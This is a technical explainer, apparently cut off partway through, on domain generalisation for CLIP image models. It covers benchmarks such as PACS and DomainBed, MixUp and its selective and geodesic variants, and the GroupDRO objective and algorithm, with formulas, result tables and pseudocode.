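# Domain generalisation for CLIP-style image models: MixUp, GroupDRO, VREx and learned prompts

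## The task, the model and the benchmarks

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources, called domains, so that it also works on data from a domain not used in training. In image classification, domains are usually picture styles or camera locations. For example, a classifier might learn to tell dogs from horses in photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then have to do the same in pencil sketches. Models tend to be much less accurate on the new domain. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to name the animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It got 19% of the images wrong at camera sites used in training and 41% wrong at new sites.

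Much recent work on domain generalisation starts from CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on 400 million captioned images and which can classify many kinds of picture without further training. Four common ways of adapting it to a given set of classes are MixUp, which trains on blends of examples; GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the domain with the highest loss; VREx, which penalises differences in loss between domains; and prompt learning, which replaces the hand-written words around a class name with trainable vectors.

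### The formal setting

Suppose there are m source domains. Domain e supplies a dataset D^e of n_e labelled images, drawn independently from a distribution P_e over images x and labels y. The classes are the same in every domain. For a model f with parameters θ and a loss function ℓ that measures the error on one example, the domain risk is the expected loss on that domain:

$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

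The average loss over D^e estimates R_e. The target domain has its own distribution, P_{m+1}, and the aim is to find parameters with a low R_{m+1} without using any images from that domain, labelled or unlabelled. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses this setting and introduces DomainBed, a software suite for comparing methods under equal conditions.

The source data do not determine the value of R_{m+1}. Generalising to the target requires something to stay constant between the source domains and the target, and each method relies on an assumption about what that is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable, and they point out that ordinary training also relies on one, that test data come from the same distribution as training data.

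Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the source datasets and minimises the average loss over all n = n_1 + … + n_m examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} \frac{n_e}{n}\, \hat{R}_e(\theta)$$

where the hat marks the estimate from D^e. Large domains therefore count for more. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, wrote the objective with a weight of 1/m for each domain instead. How much this matters depends on the data. Their own dataset, PACS, has 1,670 photographs, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, by the count in *Fuse and Attend* (2022). With sketches as the target, the three sources make up 28%, 34% and 39% of the pool, which is close to equal. With photographs as the target, sketches alone make up 47%. DomainBed hands every algorithm one batch of images per source domain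 at each update, so with batches of equal size its ERM is the equally weighted kind.

### Domain adaptation and subpopulation shift

In domain adaptation, the target is known in advance and unlabelled images from it are available during training. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this to distinguish it from domain generalisation. The extra images help a lot, because a method can compare source and target features directly or treat the model's own confident predictions on target images as provisional labels. Test-time adaptation also uses unlabelled target images, but the model adjusts to them as they come in, after training. Scores from either setting are not comparable with domain generalisation scores, even on the same dataset. The literature does not always use these names strictly. Beery and colleagues, for example, described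 recognition at a new camera site as domain adaptation, though their training set held no images from the test sites.

Subpopulation shift is a different problem, and one easily confused with domain generalisation because the two share much of their vocabulary. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts taken from real applications, put both into one notation. All data come from a mixture of domains, with one set of mixture weights at training time and another at test time:

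$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

In domain generalisation, the training and test data have no domains in common. For example, a tumour detector might be trained on slides from some hospitals and used at another. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, but the proportions change. For example, a filter for toxic comments must work for each of several demographic groups, some of them rare in the training data. Success is usually measured by average error on the test domains in domain generalisation, and by error on the worst domain in subpopulation shift. Some problems combine the two. In one of the WILDS datasets, the task is to predict land use in satellite images from later years than the training images (new domains) but from the same regions of the world (old ones), and the model must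 score well in every region.

The distinction matters most for GroupDRO, whose best-known results concern subpopulation shift. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it on datasets including Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. All four combinations of bird and background occur in training, but the rarest, waterbirds on land, accounts for only 56 of 4,795 examples. ERM with standard settings reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on the worst group. GroupDRO with a strong penalty on large weights raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. The GroupDRO objective covers any reweighting of the groups in the training set, but a domain of sketches is not a reweighting of photographs, paintings and cartoons. The Waterbirds result is therefore some reason to try GroupDRO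 on a new domain, but it does not show that the method will help there.

### How CLIP works

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together. The image encoder, a convolutional network of the ResNet family or a Vision Transformer, turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder, a transformer, does the same for a caption. A learned linear map then projects each vector into a shared space. Scaling the projected vectors to unit length makes their dot product equal to the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine near 1 means that the image and text vectors point in nearly the same direction.

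Pretraining is contrastive, which is to say that the model learns by telling true pairs from false ones. Each batch holds N images with their N captions (N was 32,768), and the two encoders yield an N × N table of cosine similarities, in which only the N entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs. Write v_i for the vector of image i and t_i for that of its caption. The loss on the image side is

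$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

The loss on the text side swaps the roles of images and captions, and the total loss is the mean of the image-side and text-side losses. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. It starts at 0.07, and training adjusts it along with the weights. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100 to keep training stable, so τ cannot fall below 0.01. They first tried training the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but gave that up because it was too slow.

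To classify a picture without further training, one treats the class names as candidate captions. Each of the C names goes into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns the results into vectors t_1 to t_C. For an image with vector v, the probability of class c is a softmax over cosine similarities divided by the temperature:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp(\cos(v, t_k)/\tau)}$$

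This is the zero-shot rule, and CLIP used in this way is zero-shot CLIP. Take a sketch of a horse, three classes, τ = 0.01 and some invented similarities:

| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Similarity / τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.24 | 24 | 0.047 |
| A photo of a horse. | 0.27 | 27 | 0.946 |
| A photo of a giraffe. | 0.22 | 22 | 0.006 |

The similarities are close together, and the low temperature spreads them out. At τ = 0.07, the same three numbers would give the horse a probability of only 0.47. Small changes in the text vectors therefore have large effects. If the dog prompt scored 0.26 instead of 0.24, the horse's probability would drop to 0.73 at τ = 0.01. The loss on this image, which is the negative log probability of the correct class, would rise from 0.06 to 0.32.

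The wording of the prompt affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (a crane is a bird or a machine), and captions on the web are rarely a single word. On ImageNet, a standard dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points from the template above and a further 3.5 from averaging the text vectors of 80 templates. Such gains from hand-written prompts naturally suggest learning the prompt instead.

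### Adapting CLIP to the source domains

The zero-shot rule is a linear classifier. The score of class c is the dot product of the image vector with a weight vector from the text encoder. A linear probe has nearly the same form, but it learns its weights from labelled images while the image encoder stays frozen. Full fine-tuning also updates all the weights of the backbone, the pretrained network, on the source data.

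Adapting CLIP to one dataset can make it less accurate on others. Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to CLIP's features on ImageNet, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. On seven other datasets with related classes but different kinds of image, average accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy dropped by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic and other renditions, and by 2.8 points on ImageNet Sketch. The only clear improvement was on ImageNetV2, whose makers had closely followed the procedure used to create the original. The experiment had a single source domain. Training on several might do less damage, since a feature that works in photographs, paintings and cartoons is more likely to work in sketches. Radford and colleagues said that they did not know whether full fine-tuning would have the same effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey,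 *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, that direct tuning on too little data can disturb the match between image and text vectors that zero-shot classification depends on. A method for adapting CLIP therefore has two baselines to beat, ERM on the source data and the unadapted model.

Training on the source domains requires choosing which examples to use, how to combine the losses on the m domains into a single number to minimise, and which parameters to update. Plain ERM uses the examples unchanged and averages the losses.

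DomainBed's version of MixUp blends images from random pairs of domains, blends their labels to match, and otherwise trains as ERM does. GroupDRO and VREx leave the examples unchanged but combine the domain risks differently. GroupDRO replaces the equal weights 1/m with weights that grow for the domains with higher loss, while VREx keeps the average and adds a penalty on the variance of R_1 to R_m. Unlike ERM, both require a domain label for each training image. Prompt learning keeps the same examples and objective but changes which parameters are trained. CoOp (Context Optimization), which established the approach for CLIP, freezes both encoders and trains only a short sequence of vectors that replaces the words "A photo of a".

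MixUp, GroupDRO and VREx can each be combined with learned prompts. One can train a prompt, train a linear probe or fine-tune the full model with MixUp's blended images, GroupDRO's weights or VREx's penalty. A comparison between a learned prompt and a fully fine-tuned model that used GroupDRO changes both the objective and the trainable parameters, so a gap between the two scores cannot be attributed to either one alone.

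### The five standard datasets

Most comparisons use some or all of five datasets in DomainBed. The sizes below are for DomainBed's versions. The last column gives the accuracy, averaged over target domains, that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ERM with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, not CLIP.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 7 | 9,991 | 85.7% |
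| VLCS | VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101, SUN09 | 5 | 10,729 | 77.4% |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real | 65 | 15,588 | 67.5% |
| TerraIncognita | camera sites L38, L43, L46, L100 | 10 | 24,788 | 47.2% |
| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 | 41.2% |

The four domains of VLCS are older collections of photographs, which differ because different people gathered them in different ways. *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021) lists the classes as bird, dog, car, chair and person. Li, Yang and colleagues built PACS because they thought benchmarks like VLCS were too easy. They took the categories common to several collections of photographs and drawings (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) and added paintings and cartoons from Google Images. Features from a pretrained network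 separated the domains of PACS much more clearly than those of VLCS. They also argued that the new task was better motivated, since one can always gather more photographs, whereas sketches, or paintings in a given style, may be scarce.

OfficeHome and DomainNet came from work on domain adaptation, and researchers on domain generalisation reused them by withholding the target images from training. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects. Its "product" images have no background, and its "real" images were taken with an ordinary camera. Its "art" domain mixes sketches, paintings and ornament, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), so a domain in these benchmarks need not be a single style. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018)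 introduced DomainNet, which is nearly 60 times the size of PACS and has by far the most classes.

TerraIncognita is a smaller version of Beery and colleagues' wildlife-camera dataset, which covers 20 sites in the American Southwest and 15 classes of animal. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes between pictures, and a model can come to rely on it. A change in class frequencies is an unlikely explanation for the loss of accuracy at new sites, because the sites share a region and its species, and the overall mix of classes was similar at the old and new sites. The background does not fully explain the loss. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, error fell to 8% at known sites and 20% at new ones, but the ratio between the two did not shrink.

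Researchers dispute how well these datasets represent real use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz objected to the case for PACS on the grounds that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would do best to collect and label a few. Koh and colleagues argued more broadly that shifts such as the one from cartoons to photographs are useful for controlled study but do not generally resemble those that arise in deployment, and that robustness to one kind of shift need not carry over to another. They cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. Of the five datasets, TerraIncognita comes closest to a real problem, since biologists do install new cameras and want their existing classifiers to work on them. A practitioner therefore has more reason to worry about a method that gains on PACS and loses on TerraIncognita than about one that does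 the opposite.

### Holding out each domain in turn

The test protocol is the same for all five datasets. The model trains on every domain except one, the target, and its score is its accuracy on the target. This is repeated with each domain as the target, and the dataset's score is the plain average. PACS therefore requires four separately trained models per method, and the five datasets together require 22. DomainBed randomly splits each domain into 80% for training or final testing and 20% for choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). It matters a good deal whether the target's 20% may be used in that choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and target, and ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices so that their error bars would include variation from the hyperparameter search.

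Accuracy varies widely between the domains behind each average. On PACS, ERM's 85.7% is the average of 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on art paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 77.9% on cartoons. The photographs leave almost no room for improvement, especially for a network already trained on ImageNet photographs. A method that gained four points on sketches and nothing elsewhere would raise the average by one point. On DomainNet, accuracy ranged from 60.6% on real photographs to 12.8% on quickdraw, a collection of rapid doodles.

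The high score on photographs also points to a limit of the protocol, which keeps target images out of adaptation but does not control what was in the backbone's pretraining data. Those 400 million web images may well include many sketches, cartoons and pieces of clip art.

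## MixUp: training on blends of images, labels or embeddings

MixUp trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples and of their labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *mixup* for ordinary classification, where training and test data come from the same distribution. Domain generalisation researchers later adopted it.

### The blending formula

Write each label y as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. MixUp picks two training examples at random and combines them:

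$$x' = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y' = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

Averaging two images pixel by pixel produces something like a double exposure. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the hyperparameter α controls how even the blends are. As α approaches 0, λ is almost always close to 0 or 1, so one image is nearly untouched and MixUp reduces to ERM. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely, and at large α, most blends are close to half and half. At α = 0.2, one image has more than 90% of the weight in about two-thirds of blends, compared with a fifth at α = 1.

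The best α depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved on ERM, while large values led to underfitting, where the model does not fit even its training images well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they used α = 1 and cut the error of one network from 5.6% to 4.2%. Longer training increased the benefit. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, MixUp lowered the error from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 passes through the data, and from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200.

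Suppose that x_i is a photographed dog, x_j is a sketched horse and λ = 0.7. The blended label is then 0.7 dog and 0.3 horse. If the model gives the blend a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.3 for horse, the cross-entropy loss is

$$0.7(-\ln 0.6) + 0.3(-\ln 0.3) \approx 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$$

The lowest possible loss on this blend is 0.61, when the model predicts exactly 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for horse. A more confident prediction of 0.98 for dog and 0.01 for horse would give a loss of 1.40. CLIP's low temperature makes soft targets like 0.7 and 0.3 hard to match, because at τ = 0.01 the image's cosine similarities to dog and horse must differ by only 0.0085 to produce that ratio.

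### Pairs from two source domains

Two images picked at random from three equally large domains come from different domains two-thirds of the time. Inter-domain MixUp, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included in DomainBed, chooses two different domains first, then an image from each. In the pseudocode below, CE is the cross-entropy loss.

```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch (X_e, Y_e) of equal size from each source domain e = 1, ..., m
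    put the m domains in a random order d_1, ..., d_m, and let d_(m+1) = d_1
    total = 0
    for k = 1, ..., m:
        i = d_k,  j = d_(k+1)
        draw λ from Beta(α, α)
        X = λ X_i + (1 − λ) X_j
        P = the model's class probabilities for X
        total = total + λ CE(P, Y_i) + (1 − λ) CE(P, Y_j)
    update the trainable parameters to reduce total / m
```

The method needs domain labels to form the pairs, but it treats all domains alike and does not track which has the highest loss.

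Wang, Li and Kot (2020), in *Heterogeneous Domain Generalization via Domain Mixup*, tested two variants on a harder problem, in which the target has new classes as well as a new domain. They trained a ResNet-18 on six datasets, including ImageNet, traffic signs and house numbers, and then fitted a simple classifier to its features on four others, including aircraft and flowers. Average accuracy was 40.3% for a network trained on the pooled data, 43.0% with blends of two images, and 44.3% with blends of six, one from each source. Part of the gain may come from extra training, because the networks trained on blends started from the pooled network's weights. Accuracy rose and then fell as α increased, and Wang and colleagues suspected that underfitting caused the fall.

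For the standard task, where the classes stay the same, results with a ResNet-50 are mixed. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) reports DomainBed runs in which inter-domain MixUp scored 84.4% on PACS, compared with 85.6% for ERM, and 68.9% on OfficeHome, compared with ERM's 67.9%. *HMOE* (2022) repeated the benchmark with a better-pretrained ResNet-50, and MixUp came second among all the methods.

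### Why blending might help on a new domain

One argument for MixUp is that it makes predictions vary more smoothly between training examples. ERM doesn't constrain predictions there, whereas MixUp trains the model to change its prediction in proportion to the blend. Zhang and colleagues tested this on blends of CIFAR-10 images. Compared with a network trained by ERM, the MixUp network less often predicted a class that belonged to neither original image, and its output changed less when the input changed slightly. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) explains the effect mathematically by rewriting the MixUp objective as ERM on transformed examples, with zero-mean random noise added to both inputs and labels. If a target domain lies between the source domains, predictions that vary smoothly there should be more reliable.

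The other argument is that blending weakens domain cues. If most of the horses in the source data are sketches, a model can use pencil lines as evidence for "horse". In blended images, pencil lines appear at varying strengths and on top of other animals, so they should become less useful for identifying horses.

The evidence for this second effect is poor. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how much information about the domain remained in a model's class scores by fitting a logistic regression to predict the domain from them. On handwritten digits in two colours, where the colour was the domain, the regression was right 82.9% of the time after ERM and 92.3% after MixUp with random pairs. MixUp also made the domain easier to predict on tumour slides from several hospitals and on photographs with different backgrounds,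 though by less than four percentage points. On Waterbirds, it lowered the regression's accuracy by half a point. The test did not cover pairs forced to come from two domains.

### Why it might not

Every blend lies on a line between two source images. If the sources are photographs, paintings and cartoons, averaging them will not produce thin black strokes on white paper, so MixUp does not cover a domain of sketches. *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* (2022) addresses this by adding extrapolation, which places synthetic examples beyond the two originals as well as between them.

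Pixel averages also resemble no real domain, so a model trained on them may spend capacity on a kind of image that never occurs in use. Blending the network's internal features instead keeps every input a real image, but Zhang and colleagues found this less effective on CIFAR-10. Under the same settings, error was 5.5% with ERM, 4.2% with blended pixels, 4.4% with features blended near the input and 5.4% with features blended just before the final classifier. The comparison is less clear under domain shift. *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation* reports 68.1% accuracy on OfficeHome for pixel blending and 67.3% for feature blending, but on TerraIncognita feature blending leads by 48.8% to 47.9%, with wide error margins.

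Mixed labels can also be wrong. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with inputs −1, 0 and 1, where the correct output is x². Both −1 and 1 have the label 1, so blending them equally gives the input 0 the label 1, when the correct label is 0. Averaged over all values of λ, the blended label for this pair is too high by 2/3. A model that fits the original data perfectly therefore does not minimise the MixUp loss, and training with MixUp moves it away from the correct outputs. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) also constructs data on which MixUp fails to minimise the ordinary training loss, but proves that it succeeds under mild conditions, so such failures may be uncommon.

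Blends across picture styles have a related problem, because the label weights don't account for how visible each object is. At λ = 0.7, blending the dog photograph with the horse sketch produces a slightly washed-out dog with faint lines across it, but the horse still has a label weight of 0.3. A painting of the horse would cover far more pixels and have the same weight.

### Choosing the pairs by class and domain

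Yao and colleagues proposed a selective form of MixUp called LISA (Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation). It uses two rules for choosing pairs:

- Same class, different domain: a photographed dog with a sketched dog. The label stays "dog" at every λ, while the style varies.
- Same domain, different class: a photographed dog with a photographed horse. The style stays fixed while the label varies, so style cannot help to predict it.

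For each batch, LISA picks the same-class rule with probability p_sel and otherwise the same-domain rule. Yao and colleagues set p_sel to 0.5 on Waterbirds, where background and bird type are strongly correlated. They set it to 1, which gives only same-class pairs, on their five datasets with entirely new test domains. The table shows accuracy in percent on the four of these five that are image datasets. The figures for Camelyon17 and RxRx1 are averages over the test data, and those for FMoW and MetaShift are for the worst group or domain.

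| Training | Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | FMoW (satellite images) | RxRx1 (cell images) | MetaShift (new backgrounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 | 32.8 | 29.9 | 52.1 |
| MixUp, random pairs | 71.2 | 34.2 | 26.5 | 51.3 |
| MixUp, same class and same domain | 75.5 | 32.2 | 24.4 | 52.7 |
| LISA | 77.1 | 35.5 | 31.9 | 54.2 |

LISA scored highest on all four datasets, though the Camelyon17 results varied by about six points from run to run. On MetaShift, its lead over ERM grew from 1.2 points to 4.3 as Yao and colleagues made the test backgrounds less like those in training. The results support mixing across domains less strongly than they first appear to, because on Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1 the best version of LISA ignored the domain labels and blended any two images of the same class. That version still clearly beat blending within one class and one domain, especially on RxRx1, so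 including images from other domains does seem to have helped.

In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) found another explanation for part of the gain. Choosing pairs by a rule changes how often each kind of example appears in training. In Waterbirds, 77% of the images belong to one class and 23% to the other. If every image must have a partner from the opposite class, the partners have the reverse proportions, so the images and their partners together are split evenly between the classes. Rebalancing classes is an old way to correct for skewed data and doesn't require blending.

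To separate the effects, Teney and colleagues selected pairs by the same rules but put both images into the batch unblended. On Waterbirds, the best form of selective MixUp was no better than the best simple resampling, and MixUp with random pairs was worse than ERM. On a set of online comments, the best selection rule worked better without blending. Blending did help on school yearbook portraits from different periods, where mixing same-class pairs beat ERM significantly even though that rule leaves the class proportions unchanged. In all five datasets, the classes or groups were more balanced at test time than in training, which is when rebalancing should help. When they swapped the training and test periods of the yearbook data, the methods that had helped became harmful.

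This side effect should be smaller on the DomainBed benchmarks, because DomainBed draws equal batches from each domain, which leaves no imbalance between domains to correct. Without equal batches, and with photographs as the PACS target, pairing every image with a random one from another domain would lower the share of sketches from 47% to about 41%. The mix of classes can still change with equal batches, so a fair test of selective MixUp on CLIP would need the same unblended control.

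### Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup

CLIP places image and text vectors in a shared space, so they can be blended. *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Oh, So and colleagues, 2022) blends them to reduce the modality gap, which is the separation between the regions that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy. An image is closer to its own caption than to other captions, but it can be even closer to unrelated images.

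Ordinary fine-tuning leaves this gap in place, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the low temperature. At τ = 0.01, the contrastive loss is nearly zero once an image is clearly closer to its own caption than to any other in the batch, so training does little to bring the two closer. Negatives are the wrong partners that the loss pushes away, and hard negatives are about as similar to the image as the right partner. Harder negatives would make the loss pull image and caption together again, so Oh and colleagues create them by blending the image and text vectors of another pair.

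CLIP's vectors have unit length and so lie on a hypersphere, the surface of a ball in many dimensions. A straight average of two of them would fall inside the ball. Geodesic MixUp moves along the shortest path on the surface instead:

$$m_\lambda(a,b) = a\,\frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta} + b\,\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}, \qquad \theta = \cos^{-1}(a\cdot b)$$

As before, λ comes from Beta(α, α). The image side of the new loss, called m²-Mix, is the contrastive loss with blends in place of the other captions:

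$$C_{m^2} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(v_i\cdot m_\lambda(v_j,t_j)/\tau)}$$

Here M is the batch size, and v_i and t_i are again the vectors of image i and its caption. Training adds the mean of this loss and its text-side counterpart to CLIP's usual loss.

In an example with invented numbers, an image has a cosine of 0.27 with its own caption, 0.20 with another caption, which is an ordinary negative, and 0.60 with that other caption's image. The other image and caption have a cosine of 0.25 with each other. A halfway blend of those two has a cosine of 0.51 with the first image. This makes the blend a hard negative, because it scores well above the correct caption, so the loss is large and training has to rearrange the embedding space. Unlike the original MixUp, this procedure makes no blended labels and does not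 pair source domains.

Oh and colleagues also blended images with images and captions with captions, and call the combination of all these losses m³-Mix. They fine-tuned CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder on 16 ImageNet photographs per class, using "a photo of" and the class name as the caption. They tested it on ImageNet and four variants: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A (photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong). Their reported averages include ImageNet itself, but the last column below leaves it out.

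| Method | ImageNet (%) | Mean of the four variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 62.1 | 47.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.4 | 42.0 |
| Fine-tuning with image–image blends | 66.0 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuning with m²-Mix | 67.0 | 43.0 |
| m³-Mix | 67.1 | 43.8 |
| m³-Mix, τ = 0.05 | 68.4 | 45.1 |
| LP-FT | 68.2 | 46.3 |
| LP-FT with m³-Mix | 68.6 | 47.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 69.0 | 48.4 |
| WiSE-FT with m³-Mix | 69.7 | 49.7 |
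| MaPLe | 65.6 | 50.4 |
| MaPLe with m³-Mix | 65.8 | 50.4 |

Fine-tuning lowered CLIP's score on the variants by almost six points, and m³-Mix recovered less than a third of that drop at the standard temperature. At the higher temperature it recovered about half, but there is no plain fine-tuning run at that temperature for comparison. Oh and colleagues did run this control for matching images to captions, and there the higher temperature alone produced most of the gain. On the variants, blending images with text did no better than blending images with images, which is evidence against the modality gap being the main cause of the drop.

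The other three methods in the table are existing ways of adapting CLIP. LP-FT trains a linear probe before fine-tuning, WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, and MaPLe learns prompts in both encoders. Adding m³-Mix improved LP-FT and WiSE-FT by about a point but did not improve MaPLe. Only WiSE-FT and MaPLe beat zero-shot CLIP on the variants, and both did so even without m³-Mix. Someone who fine-tunes CLIP would get more from averaging the weights than from m³-Mix, and could add m³-Mix afterwards. The experiment used a single source domain, so it did not test how m³-Mix performs with several.

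### Mixup-CLIPood

Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Domain Generalization for Multi-modal Object Recognition*, tested blending on three of the standard benchmarks. They started from CLIPood, an earlier method that fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder and keeps the text vectors fixed. Let I_x be the vector of image x, and T_c the text vector of class c. For an image with correct class y, CLIPood trains on the probabilities

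$$p_c(x,y) = \frac{\exp\left((I_x\cdot T_c - 0.3\,T_y\cdot T_c)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k}\exp\left((I_x\cdot T_k - 0.3\,T_y\cdot T_k)/\tau\right)}$$

The term with 0.3 lowers the score of the correct class most, so the image has to match that class by a margin. (Qiao and colleagues print the exponents with a minus sign in front, which would reward a poor match and is presumably a slip.)

Mixup-CLIPood draws a second training example (x′, y′) and a weight η from Beta(0.2, 0.2). It blends the two image vectors into ηI_x + (1−η)I_x′ and the two text vectors in the same way. An extra loss compares the model's output for the original with its output for the blend, here written (x_m, y_m):

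$$L_{\text{mix}} = \sum_c \left|\,p_c(x,y) - p_c(x_m,y_m)\,\right|, \qquad L = L_{\text{CLIPood}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{mix}}$$

MixUp trains the model to give a blend of a dog and a horse a mixed prediction, while L_mix trains it to give the blend the same prediction as the original image. Since η is as likely to be near 0 as near 1, about a third of blends consist almost entirely of the other image, which the method doesn't require to show the same class. When the classes differ, the loss pulls the predictions for, say, a dog and a horse together. Its small weight of 0.1 limits the harm, but it is hard to see why this loss should help.

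The paper's only ablation compares CLIPood with and without the extra loss. The table gives average accuracy over the four target domains, in percent.

| Image encoder | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 96.0 → 95.1 | 82.0 → 88.2 | 82.2 → 81.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.0 → 98.0 | 84.5 → 87.3 | 86.4 → 88.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 98.5 → 98.8 | 83.8 → 84.8 | 89.6 → 90.8 |

Seven of the nine averages rise. The largest gain, 6.2 points on VLCS with ViT-B/32, comes entirely from one target domain, LabelMe, where accuracy rises from 65.2% to 90.8%. No other model in the paper exceeds 76% on LabelMe, including the much larger ViT-L/14, so an error or a lucky run is a more likely explanation than the loss function. On PACS with the same encoder, three of the four scores for Mixup-CLIPood are identical to those of zero-shot CLIP, which suggests that training changed very little. The tables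 have no error bars. The gains with ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are more consistent, but Qiao and colleagues did not try ordinary MixUp in place of L_mix, or any weight other than 0.1, so it is unclear whether these gains come from their particular way of blending.

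## GroupDRO: giving more weight to the worst-performing domain

Unlike MixUp, GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) changes the training objective. It minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. In most research on GroupDRO, a group is a combination of a class and another attribute, such as waterbirds on land, but in domain generalisation each source domain is a group.

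### The objective

GroupDRO looks for the parameters that make the highest domain risk as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{e} \; R_e(\theta)$$

This is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the worst distribution in some chosen set. If the set contains every distribution close to the training data, many of its members will never occur in practice, and guarding against them can make a model needlessly cautious. GroupDRO limits the set to mixtures of known groups. A mixture gives each domain a weight q_e, where the weights are at least 0 and sum to 1, and the loss on it is

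$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e R_e(\theta)$$

The loss on a mixture of domains is a weighted average of the losses on each domain, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst domain. For example, suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on photographs, 0.5 on paintings and 1.1 on cartoons. An equal mixture has a loss of 0.6, and a mixture of half paintings and half cartoons has a loss of 0.8. No mixture has a loss above 1.1, the loss on cartoons alone. Minimising the highest domain loss therefore also minimises the highest loss over all mixtures of these domains.

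GroupDRO and ERM can rank models differently. A second model with losses of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 is worse than the first under ERM, because its average loss is higher (0.7 instead of 0.6), but better under GroupDRO, because its maximum loss is lower (0.8 instead of 1.1).

### The online algorithm

The obvious way to minimise a maximum is to find the worst domain at each step and train only on that one. An earlier algorithm for GroupDRO worked like this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually. With one batch from each source domain, it looks like this:

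```
set q_1, ..., q_m to 1/m
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch from each source domain e = 1, ..., m
    L_e = the model's average loss on the batch from domain e
    for each e:  q_e = q_e × exp(η L_e)
    divide each q_e by the sum q_1 + ... + q_m
    update the trainable parameters to reduce q_1 L_1 + ... + q_m L_m
```

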